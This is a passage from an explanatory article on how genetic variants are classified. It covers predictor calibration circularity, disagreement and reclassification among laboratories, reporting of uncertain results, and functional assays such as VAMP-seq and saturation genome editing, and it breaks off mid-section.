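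The loop can inflate a calibration even if every label is correct. Suppose a predictor gives high scores to 500 of 1,000 pathogenic variants and 50 of 1,000 benign ones. The likelihood ratio is 50%/5%, or 10. Laboratories count a high score as evidence against a benign classification, so 25 of the 50 high-scoring benign variants stay uncertain, while all the other variants are labeled correctly. Calibration leaves out uncertain variants, so only 25 of the remaining 975 benign variants (2.6%) have high scores, and the likelihood ratio appears to be 19.5. This raises the predictor from 2 points to 3 on ClinGen's scale, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

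Stenton and colleagues state that the ClinGen calibration assumes predictors played no major role in classifying its control variants. This assumption was more reasonable for the 2019 ClinVar file than for newer ones, because the rules then gave predictions only the weakest weight. Since 2022, a single score can supply 4 of the 6 points needed for a likely pathogenic classification. A test set of recent variants overlaps less with training data, but it may include more variants that predictors helped classify, as Rastogi and colleagues point out.

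The direct remedy is to use only labels that would stand without the predictor. This requires a record of the evidence behind each classification, which ClinGen's expert panels publish but ClinVar does not systematically provide. Chen and colleagues took variants from the panels' records and recalculated their points without computational evidence. In 16 genes, at least 10 variants still had a definite classification. REVEL's gene-specific evidence agreed in direction with 83–100% of these, depending on the gene, and did at least as well as genome-wide calibration in 12 of the 16 genes. Calibration by domain did less well on this cleaner test, beating genome-wide calibration in only 7 of 14 genes and performing about equally overall.

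Chen and colleagues also replaced the panels' original computational evidence for 787 variants in 23 genes with their own. The number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103, and none moved between the pathogenic and benign sides. Overconfident thresholds would also reduce the number of uncertain variants, so the drop doesn't prove that the new classifications are right.

These tests cover few genes, and they favour variants with enough other evidence to classify. Removing the predictor's influence therefore increases the bias toward easier cases. Stenton and colleagues ask laboratories to record which predictor and version they used, so that later researchers can find labels it did not influence.

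### Training on laboratory results

FuncVEP, a predictor from Bilkent University in Turkey, tries to avoid circularity at the training stage. Kayaalp and colleagues trained it on whether variants damage the protein in laboratory experiments, rather than on whether doctors consider them pathogenic. They used 18,556 variants from 1,576 genes, about half labelled damaging and half neutral.

Clinical data still influenced the labels in several ways. Some labels came from descriptions of experiments that a language model had picked out of ClinVar submissions. Kayaalp and colleagues kept large experiments only if the results separated ClinVar's pathogenic and benign variants well. Of the 9,199 neutral variants, 6,641 had no experimental result. They came from the general population, and the team assumed they were harmless.

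FuncVEP comes in three versions, and the differences between them show how much it depends on other predictors. The team calibrated each version, added evidence about location and population frequency, and compared the results with ClinVar's classifications:

| Predictor | Agreement with ClinVar | Variants left in the middle of the uncertain range |
|---|---|---|
| FuncVEP with clinically trained predictors as inputs | 96% | 2% |
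| FuncVEP without clinically trained predictors | 85% | 10% |
| FuncVEP without any other predictors | 80% | 13% |
| AlphaMissense | 83% | 11% |

Only the version that uses clinically trained predictors far outperforms AlphaMissense. Kayaalp and colleagues withheld each predictor's scores for variants in its training set. This removes direct overlap, but not what the predictors had learned about whole genes or the influence of earlier predictions on ClinVar's labels. They still recommend this version for clinical use, and the version without clinically trained inputs for research.

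The figures above come from the 2025 preprint, which reported a rise in accuracy from 82% to 93% over existing predictors. *Nature Genetics* published the final paper in August 2026, after reviewers had "pushed us hard on circularity, leakage, and robustness", as Özçelik and colleagues put it. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* (2026), Geno'X's summary of the published paper, reports smaller gains in accuracy, from 78.8% to 84.6% on experimental results and from 90.1% to 92.4% on clinical classifications.

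Because FuncVEP is trained on experiments, its scores also measure damage to a protein rather than disease. A variant can damage a protein without causing disease, for example if a working second copy of the gene makes up for it. To turn the scores into evidence about disease, Kayaalp and colleagues had to calibrate them against ClinVar, so bias in ClinVar's labels can still affect the result.

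## How expert classifications disagree and change over time

Each expert label in ClinVar records one laboratory's interpretation of the evidence it had on a particular date, but geneticists treat these labels as correct answers when they calibrate a predictor against them. Researchers estimate the error in them by comparing the labels different laboratories give the same variant and by tracking how many labels change over the years. Neither method catches every error, because laboratories can share a mistake and most variants are never reassessed.

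### Agreement between laboratories

*Clinical Laboratories Collaborate to Resolve Differences in Variant Interpretations Submitted to ClinVar* (Harrison, Dolinsky and colleagues, 2017) compared the labels of four American laboratories. By January 2016, at least two of the four had classified each of 6,169 variants. They chose the same category for 62.3% of these variants. For another 26.0%, they differed only in confidence, such as pathogenic versus likely pathogenic, which seldom affects treatment. Counting both groups as agreement gives a rate of 88.3%. Agreement was higher for variants expected to destroy the gene's product (97.0%) than for missense variants (84.6%).

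Of the 724 conflicts, 508 were between VUS and a benign or likely benign label. The other 216 mattered more to patients, because one laboratory called the variant pathogenic or likely pathogenic and another did not. In 12 of these, the other laboratory called it benign or likely benign.

When two laboratories disagree, at least one label is wrong or out of date. If every variant had two labels, a disagreement rate of 11.7% would mean that at least about 6% of the labels were faulty. The true share may be higher, because two laboratories that agree can both be wrong.

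The laboratories then re-examined 242 of the conflicts, giving priority to the most serious. They shared unpublished data, discussed their reasoning and reassessed each variant independently. This resolved 211 conflicts and raised overall agreement to 91.7%. Of the 92 serious conflicts they resolved, 68 ended as VUS, 23 as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, and one as likely benign. In most of these cases, therefore, a laboratory gave up a pathogenic label and the variant's effect remained uncertain.

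For 100 of the resolved conflicts, the laboratories recorded the cause:

- 36 involved an older classification that changed under current criteria.
- 33 involved evidence that only one laboratory held.
- 17 no longer existed, because a laboratory had already changed its label but had not yet updated ClinVar.
- 14 came from different uses of the same public data.

Outdated labels thus caused about half of these conflicts. The 31 conflicts that remained after discussion came from differences in applying the rules, mostly those on laboratory experiments and population frequency.

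Harrison and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which agreement was much lower. Nine research sites classified 99 variants under the new 2015 rules and initially disagreed on 43. They resolved 29 of these through discussion. The sites had not yet adopted the rules in their daily work, and most of the variants did not come from routine testing.

Training can also reduce disagreement. *An Initial Survey of the Performances of Exome Variant Analysis* describes a test in which 53 Chinese laboratories received the same raw DNA data and symptoms for five patients. Of the 49 laboratories counted in the results, 42 found all the variants that explained the patients' symptoms. However, many applied the evidence criteria incorrectly, so their classifications differed widely. After a training programme, the same laboratories analysed five new cases and gave more consistent answers.

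### The version 4 pilot

The pilot of the draft version 4 rules measured agreement under more controlled conditions. Biesecker and colleagues gave participants at 28 institutions the evidence for 30 variants and collected an average of 26 classifications for each. On a three-level scale (disease-causing, uncertain, harmless), more than 90% of the classifications matched the expected answer for 28 of the 30 variants. On a seven-level scale, which splits the uncertain level into high, mid and low, this was true of only 19.

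The participants had the most trouble with deletions that remove part of a protein but leave the rest readable. For one of these, 16 participants chose the expected answer, likely pathogenic, and the other ten classified it as uncertain. Agreement exceeded 90% for all 14 missense variants on the three-level scale.

Clear instructions can produce near-perfect agreement on a classification that many of the experts doubt. Biesecker and colleagues also asked participants whether they believed the classification the rules had produced. For one missense variant with a single point of benign evidence from predictions, all 26 participants reached "likely benign", but 11 disagreed with that result.

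Laboratories will probably agree less often in everyday work than they did in the pilot. The pilot's organisers supplied the evidence, which removed the differences in private data that had caused a third of the resolved conflicts in 2017. They also chose variants to test particular parts of the rules, so the agreement rates do not apply to a typical laboratory's workload.

### How often labels change

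Geneticists call a reclassification towards benign a downgrade and one towards pathogenic an upgrade. The rate of reclassification depends heavily on whether they count variants or patients' reports, because some variants appear in many patients.

One commercial laboratory tested 1.45 million people for hereditary cancer between 2006 and 2016 and followed its classifications through 2018. It reclassified 2,048 of 26,670 unique VUS, or 7.7%. These variants accounted for 46,890 of the 184,327 VUS results it had reported, or 24.9%. A reclassified VUS had appeared in about 23 results on average, compared with about six for one that stayed uncertain.

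A patient who wants to know how likely a VUS result is to change needs the rate per report, but a researcher testing a predictor on a list of variants needs the rate per unique variant, because each variant appears on the list once.

The same laboratory rarely changed its definite labels. It moved 61 of 9,112 pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants (0.7%) to a different clinical category, and 15 of 8,995 benign or likely benign ones (0.2%).

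Rates per unique variant were similar in two other large cohorts. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023) followed 1.69 million people whom the company Invitae had tested for many kinds of inherited disease (*Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*). Hahn, Mighton and colleagues followed patients in Ontario, mostly from hereditary cancer clinics (*Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*).

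Two smaller studies counted patients' results instead. Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues (2025), in *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry*, examined 932 people at risk of breast cancer in Michigan. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* examined 1,743 people in Southern California.

| Cohort | What it counts | Share that changed | Downgrades among the changes | Time to change |
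|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cancer laboratory, 2006–2018 | 26,670 unique VUS | 7.7% | 91% | Median 1.2 years for downgrades, 1.9 for upgrades |
| Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2014–2022 | 512,983 unique VUS | 7.3% | 80% | Mean 2.6 years for downgrades, 1.9 for upgrades |
| Hahn and colleagues, 2012–2022 | 8,075 unique variants of all categories | 7.2% | 85% (VUS only) | – |
| Pleasant and colleagues, 2013–2023 | 1,032 VUS results | 20% | 92% | Mean 2.8 years |
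| *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification*, 1996–2017 | 1,816 results, none benign | 17.3% | 90% | Median 3.6 years |

Downgrades outnumber upgrades in every cohort. They also came sooner than upgrades at the cancer laboratory, but later at Invitae.

Reclassification rates also vary between clinics. *A multicenter study of clinical impact of variant of uncertain significance reclassification* reports that 8.1% of people with a VUS at four US cancer centres had it reclassified, and the rate ranged from 4.8% to 20.2% between centres. *Characterization of variant reclassification and patient re-contact in a cancer genetics clinic* (2022) reports that 8.4% of 2,503 variants at one cancer genetics service were reclassified over 24 years.

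These rates are low partly because laboratories don't reassess most variants. In Ontario, the laboratory had reassessed only 1,912 of the 8,075 variants, and it changed the classification of 578 of those, or 30%. About four in ten of these changes were only in confidence, such as from likely benign to benign.

### The evidence behind the changes

Chen, Facio and colleagues compared the evidence for VUS that Invitae had reclassified with the evidence for those that stayed uncertain. Clinical evidence, meaning information about patients and their families, was 55 times as common among upgraded VUS as among those that stayed uncertain, and 18 times as common among downgraded ones. Experimental evidence was 12 times as common among upgraded VUS and three times as common among downgraded ones.

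The biggest difference was for evidence that the patient has a variant that both parents lack. Invitae had used this evidence more than 1,000 times as often for upgraded VUS as for VUS that remained uncertain. A laboratory can get it only by testing the parents, so whether a VUS is reclassified depends partly on whether the parents are available and willing to be tested.

Invitae's own computational tools also contributed to at least half of the upgrades in genes for hereditary cancer, eye disease and blood disorders. A researcher who later tests a new predictor on these upgraded variants is partly checking one program against another, which is the circularity that calibration is meant to avoid.

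Outsiders often cannot reconstruct why a label changed. In *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked 339 citations given in ClinVar for seven *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants that had moved from VUS to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. In 41 cases the cited paper did not mention the variant, and in another 99 it mentioned the variant without classifying it. Of the 274 citations for a pathogenic label, 75 were to papers that classified the variant as a VUS.

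Some of these papers may still contain useful data, since a paper can report an experiment without classifying the variant. Laboratories also rely on unpublished evidence. ClinVar listed one variant as pathogenic from about 2010, but no publication supported that label until 2018. Seven variants are too few to estimate a general error rate, but they show how hard it can be to check a label from its citations.

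### Dividing the uncertain category

In the cohorts above, only 8–20% of the VUS that laboratories resolved turned out to be pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so most of them were probably near the bottom of the category's 10–90% range for the probability of being pathogenic. Doctors and patients can't see this because all VUS get the same label.

Four American laboratories (Baylor Genetics, Labcorp, Mass General Brigham and Quest Diagnostics) have each divided VUS into high, mid and low for a decade or more. They pooled their records for 151,368 variants of all categories, covering periods between 2016 and early 2024. Where a label changed, these were the ratios of downgrades to upgrades, counting moves between the three VUS grades:

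| Starting grade | Downgrades for each upgrade |
|---|---|
| VUS-high | 1.4 |
| VUS-mid | 6.0 |
| VUS-low | 9.0 |

No VUS-low variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic for a single-gene disease. Those that moved up usually moved only to VUS-mid. VUS-high variants changed most often, at 10.2%, but made up only 4% of the total.

The result for VUS-low is also a rough test of the points scale. In draft version 4, this grade covers variants with 0 or 1 points. With a prior of 10%, between 10% and 19% of such variants should be pathogenic. If that held for the four laboratories' VUS-low variants, some should eventually have been reclassified as likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Possible explanations are that the true prior is lower than 10%, that the laboratories used the grade for variants with some benign evidence, or that too few of the variants received a second review.

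*The ten year evolution of Sherloc, a points-based framework*, a preprint from November 2025, compares each variant's score in Invitae's points system, Sherloc, with the direction of later changes in its classification. It reports that the score explained 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio of upgrades to downgrades. The Bayesian model predicts this pattern, because points are a logarithmic measure of odds. But part of the pattern is automatic, since a variant of uncertain significance with a high score needs less new evidence to be reclassified as likely pathogenic.

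### Is "likely pathogenic" at least 90% certain?

If likely pathogenic means at least 90% certain, at most 10% of likely pathogenic classifications should turn out to be benign. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* tests this with 36,808 such classifications that laboratories made after 1 January 2016 and submitted to ClinVar by July 2019.

On the points scale, likely pathogenic runs from 6 points (a 90% probability of being pathogenic) to 9 points (98.8%). The expected number of benign variants among the 36,808 classified as likely pathogenic is therefore between about 450 and 3,680. By July 2019, laboratories had reclassified six of the 36,808 as benign or likely benign.

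This looks like great caution on the laboratories' part, but they had changed only 796 of the labels in total. They had moved 625 to pathogenic and 165 back to VUS. The estimated accuracy depends on what happens to those 165:

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count only moves to pathogenic or benign | 625 / 627 | 99.7% |
| Also count moves to likely benign | 625 / 631 | 99.1% |
| Assume the 165 will later resolve like other VUS | (625 + 42) / 796 | 83.8% |

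In ClinVar, 25.4% of the VUS that laboratories had resolved went to the pathogenic side. The last method applies this rate to the 165 variants, which gives 42. Harrison and Rehm, who ran the test, regard 83.8% as a worst case for these data, because a variant once classified as likely pathogenic is more likely than an ordinary VUS to prove pathogenic.

Results were worse for missense variants. Among variants whose likely pathogenic label changed, laboratories had upgraded 71.1% of missense variants, compared with 88.7% of those expected to destroy the gene's product. Extending the worst-case method to missense variants gives about 78%. These figures matter for anyone testing missense predictors such as REVEL or AlphaMissense.

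All these percentages describe the 2.2% of labels that changed, so we can learn little from them about the other 36,012. Re-reviewing every variant in a group would avoid this problem, and *Re-evaluation and re-analysis of 152 research exomes* describes a small re-review done five years after the original reports. Of 20 variants first called likely pathogenic, the reviewers called six pathogenic, kept five as likely pathogenic, moved eight to VUS and left one unclassified because its gene's link to disease was uncertain.

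The reviewers downgraded 8 of the 20 likely pathogenic variants (40%) to variants of uncertain significance (VUS), while laboratories had downgraded 0.5% of those in ClinVar. The sample is small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 64%, and research findings may rest on weaker evidence than clinical ones. Even so, the gap suggests that many labels in ClinVar are unchanged because nobody has reviewed them again. None of the 20 was reclassified as benign or likely benign, and 35 of the 37 variants originally called pathogenic stayed pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

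Invitae gave a much more favourable figure in an interview in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification*, where it said new data had confirmed 99.9% of "likely" calls. This figure combines likely pathogenic and likely benign calls. In ClinVar, likely benign calls are nearly four times as common as likely pathogenic ones and seldom move to another clinical category, so a combined figure can be high even if likely pathogenic calls are less reliable.

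### Why past changes are a poor guide to error

New evidence usually prompts a review, so the variants that laboratories revisit are not a random sample. Most laboratories reassess a variant when it turns up in another patient. Common variants therefore get more reviews, and they are also more likely to be benign. This may explain part of the excess of downgrades.

Upgrades can instead outnumber downgrades when variants are reassessed on request. *Impact of Variant Reclassification* covers 258 VUS that the Greenwood Genetic Center reassessed for this reason between 2019 and 2024. The center upgraded 17.4% of them and downgraded 10.5%. People may be more likely to request a review when a variant seems to fit a patient's illness, which would favour upgrades.

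Recent labels have also had less time to change. In the Michigan study, the odds of reclassification fell by about 19% for each later year of testing. The Southern California study recorded changes between 63 days and 20.2 years after the first report, so the ClinVar test, which covered three and a half years, would have missed many of them. The preprint on Sherloc reports that reversals fell from 0.45% of classifications under an early version of the system to 0.011% under a recent one. The system may have improved, but the recent classifications have also had less time to be reversed.

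A variant's classification can change when the rules change, even without new evidence about the variant. The four laboratories that divide their VUS into subclasses expect many VUS-low variants to become likely benign under version 4, which requires less benign evidence than the 2015 rules. A future researcher who counted these variants as resolved uncertainties would mistake the effect of a lower threshold for new knowledge.

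Experts change more classifications when they deliberately re-review past ones than they do in routine care. Sentell and Zawati (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, cite a review of earlier studies in which proactive re-review changed an average of 31% of classifications, compared with about 20% in routine care. The proactive results ranged from 4.7% to 100%, so the average poorly predicts the rate for any particular set of variants.

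### Pathogenic labels in healthy people

Researchers can check classifications against the genotypes of healthy people, without relying on laboratories to revisit their own work. If an adult carries a genotype that should have caused severe illness in infancy, the pathogenic label is probably wrong. Sharo, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time*, used this method on 48 metabolic disorders that California screens for at birth.

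They searched the DNA of 2,504 adults in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public collection from five continental groups. These disorders together affect about one newborn in 3,200, so fewer than one of the adults should have had any of them. The researchers first removed variants with an overall population frequency above 5%, which the 2015 rules treat as benign. They then counted the people whom each database's labels would mark as affected:

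| Database | People marked as affected, 2014 | People marked as affected, 2020 | Per 1,000 disease-causing labels, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar | 8 | 1 | 0.22 |
| HGMD, including "likely" entries | 126 | 157 | 25 |

Relative to the number of disease-causing labels, false alarms fell by 97% in ClinVar and by 26% in HGMD. HGMD's rate fell because the database grew faster than its number of false alarms. Sharo and colleagues think ClinVar improved more because its submitters revise labels more often. ClinVar's submitters had reclassified pathogenic and likely pathogenic variants about six times as often as HGMD had revised the equivalent labels.

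One variant in the gene *MMAB* shows how such errors arise. Papers from 2002 and 2006 each described a patient with a rare metabolic disease who carried three variants in the gene, including this one. The variant was absent from the healthy people the researchers had tested, and it entered ClinVar as pathogenic in 2016. Larger databases later showed that its frequency is about 1% in people of African ancestry. At that frequency, about one person in 10,000 would inherit two copies, but the disease affects fewer than one in 50,000. Other laboratories have since classified the variant as benign or uncertain.

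This method finds only some wrong labels. In these mostly recessive disorders, a person usually needs two faulty copies of the gene to become ill. For a variant with a frequency of 0.1%, the expected number of people with two copies among 2,504 is 0.0025. A wrong label on a variant that rare would almost certainly go undetected, and most variants are even rarer. The method also cannot detect harmful variants labeled benign.

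### Differences between ancestry groups

Sharo and colleagues found that HGMD's errors fell disproportionately on people of African ancestry, who made up 26% of the 1000 Genomes sample but 60% (94 of 157) of the people HGMD's labels marked as affected in 2020. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed variants with a frequency above 5% in any one continental group, as newer guidance recommends. A variant that is common in only one group can look rare in an overall average. ClinVar's labels showed no significant difference by ancestry, but they marked at most nine people as affected in any year, so the test had little power to find one.

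Uncertain results are also more common in some populations than in others. In the Invitae cohort, Pacific Islanders had one VUS for every 46 genes sequenced, and Ashkenazi Jewish people had one for every 71. Databases hold less information about underrepresented groups, which makes it harder for laboratories to show that a variant is too common to cause disease.

It is less clear whether ancestry affects how often a VUS changes. In Michigan, laboratories had reclassified 19% of VUS results in White patients, 23% in Black patients and 27% in Asian patients. Neither these differences (p = 0.25) nor those in time to reclassification were statistically significant. But the study included only 56 VUS results from Asian patients. After adjustment for other factors, their odds of reclassification could have been anywhere from 12% lower to 3.2 times higher than those of White patients, so the study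 does not rule out a substantial difference.

Other studies did find differences, though not always in the same direction. At the four US cancer centres, Black patients made up 13.6% of the sample and 19.0% of those with a reclassified VUS, while Asian patients made up 6.3% and 3.5% respectively. In Southern California, rates were highest in minority groups overall, but the pattern was different for *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* than for other genes. Some of these differences may reflect where patients were tested, since rates varied fourfold across the four cancer centres.

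### Which uncertain results to report

ACMG's official statement on these problems, *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026), advises laboratories to report a VUS if it is relevant to the patient's symptoms. It generally advises against reporting one to a person without symptoms, for example in population screening. The main reason is that the prior probability that a variant causes disease is higher when its gene matches the patient's illness.

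Reporting also makes it possible to gather more evidence. Of the more than 4 million variants in ClinVar, 78% were submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have been seen in only one person. If the laboratory does not tell that person's doctor about the variant, nobody is likely to test the relatives.

Mighton and colleagues strongly recommend that laboratories print the VUS grade on reports, so that doctors can concentrate on VUS-high variants. Laboratories could move VUS-low variants to a supplement, or omit them where a positive result is unlikely. They acknowledge that with less follow-up, fewer VUS-low variants may be reclassified as benign, and they rely on data sharing and more diverse population databases to resolve these variants instead.

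There are exceptions for people without symptoms. For example, if one partner carries a pathogenic variant for a recessive disease, a laboratory may report a VUS-high in the same gene in the other partner, with consent and genetic counselling.

The working group surveyed 828 people in 43 countries, and most supported its proposals. Patients and their representatives wanted laboratories to report uncertain results in more situations than doctors and laboratory staff did. Only 36 respondents were patients or their representatives, and patient organisations had recruited them, so they may not represent the views of most patients.

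### Who has to review old results

An updated classification helps a patient only if the patient learns of it. *Imprecision medicine* compares the medical records of 5,158 patients with ClinVar. At least 1.6% of the classifications in the records were out of date. In 26 cases, the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but never told the patient. Andrew Stergachis, one of the researchers, told the Brotman Baty Institute that this number "should be zero".

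The ACMG statement encourages but does not require laboratories to update reports. If a laboratory cannot update them all, it should start with reports where a pathogenic or benign label has changed to VUS or to its opposite, because doctors do not expect these changes and may already have acted on the old label. Changes from VUS to a definite category come next, and changes in confidence, such as likely pathogenic to pathogenic, come last.

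No law explicitly requires laboratories to re-review old results routinely, according to Sentell and Zawati. They describe an American case, *Williams v. Quest/Athena*, that followed a child's death. The laboratory had not originally classified the child's variant as pathogenic, and the plaintiff argued that a correct classification could have led to different treatment. The court ruled for the laboratory because there was too little evidence that the classification had caused the death.

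Ethicists disagree about whether there is a moral duty to reinterpret past genetic tests. Appelbaum and colleagues argue that ordering a test creates a continuing obligation to reinterpret it, and that laboratories should do so without waiting for a request. Watts and Newson reply that laboratories lack the money and staff to re-review everything, and that nobody promised patients this service when they took the test. They propose that laboratories concentrate on pathogenic labels with a high risk of being wrong, and on VUS that seem clinically important or that someone has paid them to review.

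Professional bodies mostly describe a shared responsibility. The European Society of Human Genetics is more specific. It says that laboratories have no duty to search systematically for outdated results, but that once they reclassify a variant, they must contact the doctors of all patients who may be affected. This rule could discourage laboratories from reviewing classifications, because they have to trace patients only if they reclassify a variant.

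Clinicians and laboratory directors also disagree about who should start the process. In one survey that Sentell and Zawati cite, 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should, compared with only 39% of laboratory directors. Sentell and Zawati propose that laboratories monitor new evidence and update classifications, doctors contact patients, and health systems provide the infrastructure. Mighton and colleagues add that laboratories would do this work more consistently if they were paid for it.

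## Laboratory measurements as a second check

Comparing laboratories' labels can't reveal a mistake they all share, and a variant found in only one family may never gather enough clinical evidence to be classified. Geneticists can instead create the variant in a laboratory and measure its effect on cells. A multiplexed assay does this for thousands of variants at once, including many that no patient is known to carry. Geneticists still need already classified variants to turn these measurements into evidence about disease, as they do to calibrate a predictor.

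### How the assays work

Researchers start with a pool of cells, each carrying one variant of the same gene. They grow or sort the cells to separate working versions of the gene from faulty ones, then sequence the DNA to count each variant. *Massively parallel functional genomic assays in endocrinology* explains that researchers can either edit the gene at its normal place in the genome or add a separate copy to the cell.

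Saturation genome editing uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make nearly every possible single-letter change in a stretch of a gene, at its normal location in the genome. It suits genes that cells need to survive. Researchers often use human cells with one copy of each chromosome, so that a second, intact copy can't hide the damage. Cells with a harmful variant die or grow slowly, so the variant becomes rarer in the pool. If a variant falls from 0.1% of the cells to 0.01% while harmless changes keep their share, it has probably disabled the gene. The assay can also detect variants that disturb splicing.

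Protein-abundance sequencing, known as VAMP-seq, measures how much of a protein the cell contains. Many missense variants cause disease by making a protein unstable, so that the cell breaks it down. Biar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance*, applied the method to parts of a gene behind tuberous sclerosis, a disorder that causes epilepsy and benign tumours:

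1. They attached a green fluorescent protein to each version of the TSC2 protein, so that brighter cells contained more of it.
2. A machine sorted the cells into four groups by their green glow, measured against a red marker.
3. Sequencing showed how often each variant occurred in each group.
4. Each variant's score was a weighted average, with weights from 0.25 for the dimmest group to 1 for the brightest. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the normal protein scored 1 and the least abundant variants scored about 0.

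Of the 8,891 missense variants they tested, 1,288 had low abundance, 5,740 had normal abundance and 1,863 fell in between.

Both methods have built-in controls. Synonymous variants change a letter of DNA but leave the protein the same, so they should score as normal. Nonsense variants cut the protein short and should score as damaged. Researchers therefore need no patient data to check that an assay works. But to learn whether a low score means disease, they need variants whose effect on patients is known.

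### From scores to evidence points

ClinGen's accepted method for this step is called OddsPath. Geneticists set cut-offs that divide the scores into normal, abnormal and indeterminate, then calculate a likelihood ratio from the control variants:

OddsPath for an abnormal score = share of pathogenic controls with abnormal scores / share of benign controls with abnormal scores

The ratio would be infinite if no benign control had an abnormal score, so the method adds one imaginary error in that case. With 20 benign controls and a perfect assay, the ratio is 1 divided by 1/20, or 20, which is strong evidence. The number of benign controls therefore limits an assay's evidence that a variant is pathogenic. A perfect assay needs 19 of them to reach 4 points and about 81 to reach 6, the threshold for likely pathogenic. The number of pathogenic controls likewise limits evidence that a variant is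 benign, and 1 point requires three of them.

Many genes have fewer controls than that. *Gene-based calibration of high-throughput functional assays for clinical variant classification* (Zeiberg, Tejura and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 datasets from 14 genes, and eight of the datasets had fewer than ten benign missense controls. One assay of the cancer gene *PTEN* had 205 pathogenic controls but only eight benign ones. Under OddsPath, even perfect performance on these controls would be worth less than 3 points.

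Fixed cut-offs also give every abnormal variant the same number of points, whether its score is extreme or only just past the cut-off. Zeiberg and colleagues' method, ExCALIBR, gives more points to more extreme scores. It fits two overlapping curves to the data, one for working and one for damaged versions of the gene, and estimates what share of each group of variants belongs to each curve. It then calculates the likelihood ratio at each score from the relative heights of the pathogenic and benign distributions.

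ExCALIBR also estimates a prior for each gene by comparing the controls with variants from the population catalogue gnomAD:

prior = (G − B) / (P − B)

G, B and P are the shares of gnomAD variants, benign controls and pathogenic controls that belong to the "damaged" curve. If these are 10%, 5% and 90%, the prior is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 6%. The program repeats the procedure on randomly redrawn data and uses cautious thresholds. It gives no points when the data are too uncertain to support one in either direction.

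### The price of abstention

Zeiberg and colleagues compared an early version of ExCALIBR with the categories that the assays' own developers had assigned. The published figures for the control variants give these counts:

| Result for controls | Developers' categories | ExCALIBR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 2,540 | 2,543 |
| Indeterminate | 138 | 274 |
| Wrong direction | 262 | 123 |

ExCALIBR left 136 more controls undecided and made 139 fewer errors, while the number of correct answers hardly changed.

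The trade-off was worse when Tejura and colleagues applied a later version of ExCALIBR to VUS. Compared with the developers' categories, ExCALIBR raised agreement with ClinVar's controls from 93.6% to 97.9%, but it also raised the share of VUS left indeterminate from 6.8% to 20.3%. If these agreement rates apply to the VUS that received evidence, then out of 1,000 VUS, the developers' categories would give 872 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, while ExCALIBR would give 780 correct and 17 wrong. ExCALIBR would therefore make 43 fewer errors but give 92 fewer correct answers.

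The real loss could be smaller, because the VUS near the cut-offs may have been wrong more often than the controls. A laboratory can also return to an undecided variant later, but it seldom reviews a benign label again.

### The IGVF study

Tejura and colleagues wanted to know how many VUS they could resolve with assays and predictors alone. Their project is part of the Impact of Genomic Variation on Function (IGVF) Consortium, a research programme of the US genome institute NHGRI. They measured 62,215 variants in ten genes, using VAMP-seq for three genes and saturation genome editing for seven. They added 68 published datasets for another 30 genes, bringing the total to 255,354 variants in 40 genes.

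Their workflow has four steps:

1. **Remove unsuitable variants.** These include variants on which two assays conflict, variants likely to disturb splicing, and those used to train the predictor. The team also left out one gene whose link to disease is not established.
2. **Turn each assay score into points.** ExCALIBR does this for most genes. For two genes with several datasets, the team used OddsPath on a model that combines them.
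3. **Turn the predictor's score into points.** The main analysis used REVEL, with gene-specific thresholds for eight genes and genome-wide thresholds for the rest.
4. **Add the points and read off the category.** Likely pathogenic starts at 6 points and likely benign at −1.

The team applied the workflow to VUS in ClinVar, to variants in gnomAD, and to possible single-letter missense variants that neither database contained:

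| Group | Variants | Benign or likely benign | Pathogenic or likely pathogenic | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VUS in ClinVar | 16,115 | 11,184 (69%) | 951 (6%) | 3,980 (25%) |
| Variants in gnomAD | 24,992 | 16,409 (66%) | 1,208 (5%) | 7,375 (30%) |
| Not yet observed | 90,530 | 48,773 (54%) | 7,568 (8%) | 34,189 (38%) |

The workflow gave a definite category to 75% of the VUS (12,135). It also classified 62% of the unobserved variants, so a laboratory that later finds one of these in a patient could already have its classification.

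The assays contributed more than the predictor, REVEL. Every VUS that became pathogenic or likely pathogenic had assay evidence, and 18% of them had no predictor evidence. Only 8% of those that became benign or likely benign relied on REVEL alone. Of the VUS that stayed uncertain, a third had conflicting assay and predictor evidence, and just over half lacked one or both. Of all the unresolved VUS, 698 had 4 or 5 points, so one modest clinical finding could make any of them likely pathogenic.

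Adding the points assumes that the assay and the predictor make their mistakes independently. Suppose each passes 90% of benign variants as harmless but also 20% of pathogenic ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will pass 81% of benign variants and 4% of pathogenic ones, which favours a benign classification by about 20 to 1. If they make their mistakes on the same variants, the figures are 90% and 20%, and the ratio is only 4.5 to 1. Both might wrongly pass a variant that leaves the protein stable but disables it in a subtle way. Testing the combined score on known variants can reveal shared mistakes, but only if those variants include enough subtle cases.

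### What "under 1% error" measures

Tejura and colleagues report an error rate below 1%, measured as disagreement with ClinVar on control variants. They ran the workflow on 10,228 variants that ClinVar lists as pathogenic or benign. It agreed with ClinVar on 7,085 (69%), disagreed on 67 (0.66%) and classified the other 30% as uncertain. Excluding the uncertain variants, it disagreed on 67 of 7,152, or 0.94%.

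In 62 of the 67 disagreements, the workflow called a pathogenic variant benign or likely benign. It made the opposite mistake only five times. Most of the known errors could therefore give false reassurance.

There are several reasons to expect more errors among VUS:

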